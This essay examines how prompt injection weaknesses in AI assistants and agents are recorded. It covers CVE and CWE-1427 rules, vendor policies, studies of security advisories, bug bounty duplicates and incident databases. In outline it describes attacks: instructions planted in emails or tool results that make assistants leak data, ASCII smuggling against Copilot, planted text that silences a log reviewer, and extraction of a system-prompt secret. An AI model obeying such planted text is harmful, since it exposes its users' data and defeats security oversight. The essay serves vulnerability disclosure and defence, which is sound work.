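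NVIDIA makes one exception. An attacker who adds malicious examples to a model's training data can make the model misbehave when its input contains a hidden trigger. Users can identify and avoid that specific model file, so a CVE ID may be useful, although NVIDIA thinks checks on where models and data come from are often better. The CVE rules allow for this exception, since an authority may count products that someone has modified to make them malicious.

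NVIDIA's practical argument is convincing for the general weakness. An ID for "language models sometimes obey planted text" would apply to every model and give nobody an update to install. The comparison with databases is less convincing because it assumes an answer to the question in rule 4.2.14. Developers have a secure way to pass text to a database, the parameterised query, so it makes sense to give each careless application its own ID. But people disagree about whether developers have a secure way to pass a stranger's email to a model.

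The best reply is to accept NVIDIA's questions and answer yes to both for some models. OpenAI trains its models to rank the user's instructions above those in tool results, so a model that follows a web page's instructions over its user's has failed at something its supplier trained it to do. It could hardly fail if its intended function were only to turn inputs into likely outputs. The CVE definition includes behaviour that allows someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy", and OpenAI's ranking looks like an explicit one because it is published.

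Models also differ enough for an ID to be useful, as shown by the competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported. Suppose a particular trick almost always works on a supplier's March model and almost never on its June model. Developers would know to upgrade if a record listed the March model as affected and the June model as fixed. The Kiro Web entry in CIRCL's database already does part of this by naming the five models with which the product was vulnerable. NVIDIA also says that CVEs exist to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses", but under the rules, authorities are to assign IDs whether or not a fix is available.

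Assigning vulnerability IDs to models is difficult because it is unclear when a model counts as fixed. Repairing a coding error removes it from the program, but an updated model might still follow an attacker's instruction once in 500 attempts, or far more often if the wording changes slightly. The authority assigning IDs would have to choose a set of attacks and an acceptable success rate, and no agreed standard exists for either. An ID for a model makes most sense when the failure is specific and easy to reproduce, such as a single phrase that reliably makes one version follow an attacker's instructions.

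### The CVE working group's playbook

A working group of AI and vulnerability specialists has been trying since August 2024 to decide which AI problems should get IDs. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) for December record that the group had 30 members and had prepared a survey on this question. One Board member thought clear limits were urgent because outside organisations might otherwise set them. The Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for January show that the group was drafting a document on the Program's position. Later minutes mention a sample of existing AI-related records and a playbook for assigning IDs, with a first draft due by 7 July.

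On 1 October 2025, the Board discussed the draft, which dealt with prompt injection and bugs in how software loads model files. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for that day report the group's view that "most issues arise in the applications of AI models" and not in the models themselves. The minutes give no figures for this. If the group based its view on the sample of existing records, the view reflects where authorities had assigned IDs, which isn't quite the same as where the flaws arise.

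In *No CVE, no problem?*, a blog post for the security company Zafran, Keller says the group concluded early on that a prompt injection can receive an ID if it produces a familiar security failure, such as exposing personal data, but generally should not if it only gets past detection. This is close to Microsoft's bounty rules, which also depend on the consequences. The attack on the email assistant would qualify. Keller also mentions seven problems in ChatGPT that attackers might use to leak personal data. These could have qualified under the group's distinction, but Keller gives them as examples of the kind that typically gets no ID because no discrete defect is involved.

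The Board considered publishing the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, but the Program doesn't appear to have published it. The CVE Program (2026) held a forum on AI in July 2026, but it was mainly about AI tools that find flaws in other software, and the published notes don't mention the playbook. The August 2026 revision of the rules adds no guidance specific to AI. The rules do forbid authorities to base a decision solely on the type of technology, and they list artificial intelligence as an example. An authority therefore can't refuse an ID just because the affected product is a model, though it can still refuse for the reasons NVIDIA gives.

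### What CWE-1427 implies by its name

A CVE record must also state the type or cause of the vulnerability. The CWE entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, is titled "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". MITRE places it under command injection, and its title follows the pattern of the one for SQL injection. Neutralising input means making it harmless before passing it on, so the title implies that somebody could have done this to the attacker's text and failed. The application handles that text before the model does, so the blame falls on the application's developer.

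This makes sense for many older attacks, because a developer can remove or disarm the characters that a database or command line treats specially. But an instruction planted in an email may contain no such characters. The full entry, as GCVE reproduces it, acknowledges that a model often cannot tell malicious language from the rest. Yet it rates cleaning the input, along with marking it as untrusted, as highly effective. It rates prompts that clearly separate the developer's text from the user's as moderately effective, and it gives no rating for training the model.

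In the entry's main example, an application asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE entries, and an attacker adds a request for a pirate's poem about parrots after one of the numbers. Cleaning the input works here because the developer can accept only "CWE-" followed by digits. The same check wouldn't work for an email assistant, because emails have no fixed format. In the other example, a user persuades an agent that tells jokes to reveal a secret from its system prompt. The entry proposes adding instructions against revealing it, but then recommends keeping secrets out of the prompt. The user types the attack in both examples, so neither covers text that a stranger has planted in a tool result.

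The label also gives little information about what a developer had to fix. CIRCL's record for the approval flaw in Amazon's Strands toolkit describes it as improper neutralisation of input used for prompting, but Amazon's fix had nothing to do with the wording of prompts. GitLab's first Duo flaw has the same label, and GCVE's summary names only GitLab's software and its versions, not the model that followed the instructions. A count of CWE-1427 records would include both as failures to clean input, although the Strands flaw was in permissions and the Duo flaw leaked data through a link.

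The title should bother both sides because it mentions neither excessive permissions nor a model that obeys text it should treat as data.

### What the records show

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of AI agents, some of which checked the others' work, to sort about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 into three groups. About 1.57% of the records, or roughly 2,000, were related to AI. Two thirds of these were conventional vulnerabilities in software that AI products depend on. The rest, about 0.52% of all the records, involved attacks on AI systems themselves.

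The smaller group may be undercounted. If a record's only detail is that an attacker could run commands, neither a person nor a classifier can tell that the attacker did it by manipulating a model. Maugeri recommends more detailed records, and suggests that future researchers also read the advisories linked in the records. He also found that records of attacks on AI systems became more common from 2024, which he attributes to recent efforts to disclose them.

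In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub's security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms connected with language models and found 295 matching advisories. These contained 99 different CWE labels. The most common were code injection, with 24 advisories, and command injection and the unsafe loading of stored data, with 22 each. Shifat and colleagues found no new type of coding flaw specific to language models.

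They then classified a random sample of 100 advisories by hand, using OWASP's list of the ten main risks in language model applications. An advisory could fall into more than one category:

| Risk | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Flaws in supplied models, data, tools or other dependencies | 44 |
| Excessive agency (too much autonomy or permission) | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 17 |
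| Uncontrolled use of resources | 17 |
| Unsafe handling of the model's output | 12 |

Ten of the 18 prompt injection advisories also involved excessive agency, ten involved unsafe handling of output, and seven involved both. At least 13 of the 18 therefore combined an injection with a fault in what the application allowed or how it used the model's output. This fits the view that such attacks usually need a failure in both the model and the application.

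### A finding about the flaws or about the records

The absence of a new kind of weakness is partly a real finding, because Shifat and colleagues could have found advisories describing coding mistakes that fit no existing label, and they didn't. When developers of AI software write insecure code, they mostly make mistakes that other developers were already making. The code repairs that Ma and colleagues collected also support this.

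But the records could hardly have shown a weakness in a model, because a GitHub advisory lists a software package and its affected versions. A commercial model accessed over the internet isn't a package, so a supplier that retrains one to resist injection has no reason to publish an advisory. Shifat and colleagues also point out that the advisories have no field for whether a model was involved. They had to read the documentation for 133 packages to find out which used language models in an important way.

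The choice of labels also affects the result. MITRE released CWE-1427, a label for prompt injection in language models, in November 2024, shortly before the study period. It isn't among the ten most common labels in the 295 advisories. Shifat and colleagues also list every combination of risk and label that occurred at least four times in their sample, and prompt injection with CWE-1427 isn't one of them, so at most three of the 18 prompt injection advisories had that label. The others would have appeared in a count of weaknesses as command injection, cross-site scripting or another familiar type.

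According to CWE, its AI working group exists to find and fix gaps in the catalogue's coverage of AI-related weaknesses. Cisco, whose representative helps lead the group, reports that AI-related examples have been added to the existing entries for SQL injection, path traversal and code injection. These examples help developers recognise old flaws in new products, but they also encourage developers to keep using the old labels.

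The two studies are therefore good evidence that AI software has many conventional flaws and that developers can fix them without waiting for better models, but they are weak evidence that models have few flaws of their own. A fairer comparison would need the model's name and version and the attack's success rate before and after the fix, which most current records don't include. With that information, researchers could separate cases in which a new model stopped the attack from cases in which a code change did.

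### Distinct bugs closed as duplicates

Bug bounty programmes also have to decide how many flaws there are, often before anyone requests an ID. Thacker complains that some programme managers and developers see "prompt injection" in several reports and close all but one as duplicates. He says this has cost him and other researchers money, and that confusion about root causes also leads developers to fix the wrong things first.

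A manager who thinks the flaw is that the model obeys injected instructions will count Thacker's three email bugs as one. If the manager closes two of the reports as duplicates and the developer fixes only the third, two leaks may stay open. The CVE rules support counting the bugs separately, as Thacker does, because each leak has its own fix.

Thacker advises researchers to name the bug in the title, for example "Unauthorized Email Sending via AI Agent", rather than just "Prompt Injection Vulnerability". Under his approach, if five researchers used five different wordings to leak data through the same image, their reports would count as one bug. A manager can check for duplicates by fixing the bug in the first report and then trying the attack in the second. If the attack still works, the second report isn't a duplicate.

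Managers have less and less time for such checks. Participants in the CVE Program's July 2026 forum described tenfold or greater increases in reports as people used AI to search for flaws, with many duplicates and false alarms. A manager with hundreds of reports to read will be tempted to close any that look familiar, and different bugs look alike when they are all described as "prompt injection".

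Public records can have the same problem when an authority puts several distinct vulnerabilities under one ID. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026), the Board discussed this on 2 September and planned a vote on changing "should" to "must" in the rules on limiting each ID to one vulnerability. Under the stricter wording, an authority that knew Thacker's leaks were separate could not record them together as "prompt injection in an email assistant". The count would rise from one to three, though the assistant would be no less safe.

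### Flaws that leave no record

A supplier can repair a flaw on its own servers without publishing anything. OpenAI's policy is generally not to reserve CVE IDs for such flaws, which makes some sense because customers have nothing to install. The CVE rules recommend an ID when customers need to act or assess their own risk, but they also recommend one for any vulnerability that could cause significant harm. The word "generally" in OpenAI's policy leaves room for exceptions in serious cases.

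Other companies publish more. According to the CVE Board's notes from December 2024, Microsoft began issuing CVE IDs that June for cloud flaws that need no action from customers, and Google followed. EchoLeak therefore has an ID even though Microsoft fixed Copilot on its own servers, while a similar flaw in ChatGPT might well have none. A comparison of Microsoft's and OpenAI's totals would partly reflect their publication policies, and the company that publishes more would look less secure.

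Improvements to models are even less likely to appear in the CVE list. OpenAI assigns IDs only to flaws reported by people outside the company, so flaws that its own automated attacker finds during training don't get them. If a new version of a model resists an attack that worked on the last one, developers may read about it in a system card, but the CVE list won't show a fixed model vulnerability. When an application developer blocks an attack by removing a permission from software that customers install, the fix usually gets an ID and a version number.

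Agents that companies build for their own staff are missing from the counts too. Authorities should not assign IDs for products never available to the public. A company whose internal assistant leaks mail may fix the flaw without anyone outside knowing, although many other companies' assistants may have the same flaw.

### When a demonstration becomes an incident

An incident is an event, while a vulnerability exists even if no one exploits it. The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, covers events in which an AI system allegedly harmed people, property or the environment, or nearly did. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor based on news articles. It labels an event an incident if an AI system led to harm, and a hazard if harm was plausible but had not happened.

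A researcher's demonstration should normally be classed as a hazard, but the monitor doesn't always do this. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data* describes how Johann Rehberger and other researchers found that an attacker could steal data from Copilot by combining prompt injection with ASCII smuggling, which hides information in characters that don't appear on the screen. The summary says the flaws "could lead to privacy violations" and that Microsoft had patched them, but it names no victim. The monitor still classed the case as an incident, on the grounds that a "realized" attack had directly led to data theft.

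An AI system wrote that explanation, and the page warns readers not to treat it as the OECD's official view. The confusion is understandable because researchers often attack the real product and extract real data, usually from accounts they control, and a news article about the result can read much like one about a crime. The AI Incident Database's "near harm" category is similarly open to disagreement, since an editor could count a successful demonstration on a live product as harm narrowly avoided.

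Counts of vulnerabilities and incidents can therefore move in opposite directions. If the researcher in the earlier example tests all six applications on their own accounts, the result may be six IDs and no victims. Criminals could then use only the email assistant's flaw against 1,000 people, and that flaw would still have one ID. An incident database might list those attacks as one event or several, depending on how it groups the reports.

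Many real attacks probably never reach an incident database. The email assistant's user may never notice the theft. When planted text stops a log reviewer from raising an alert, the company may discover the intrusion months later and never find the text that hid it. The intrusion would then be recorded with no mention of AI.

When a company discovers an attack, its report could help show what failed, provided it preserves the planted text, the model's version, the tool calls and any approval the user gave. An investigator could then run the same attack on another model, or on the same model with fewer permissions. These tests have to be run while the supplier still offers the version that was attacked.
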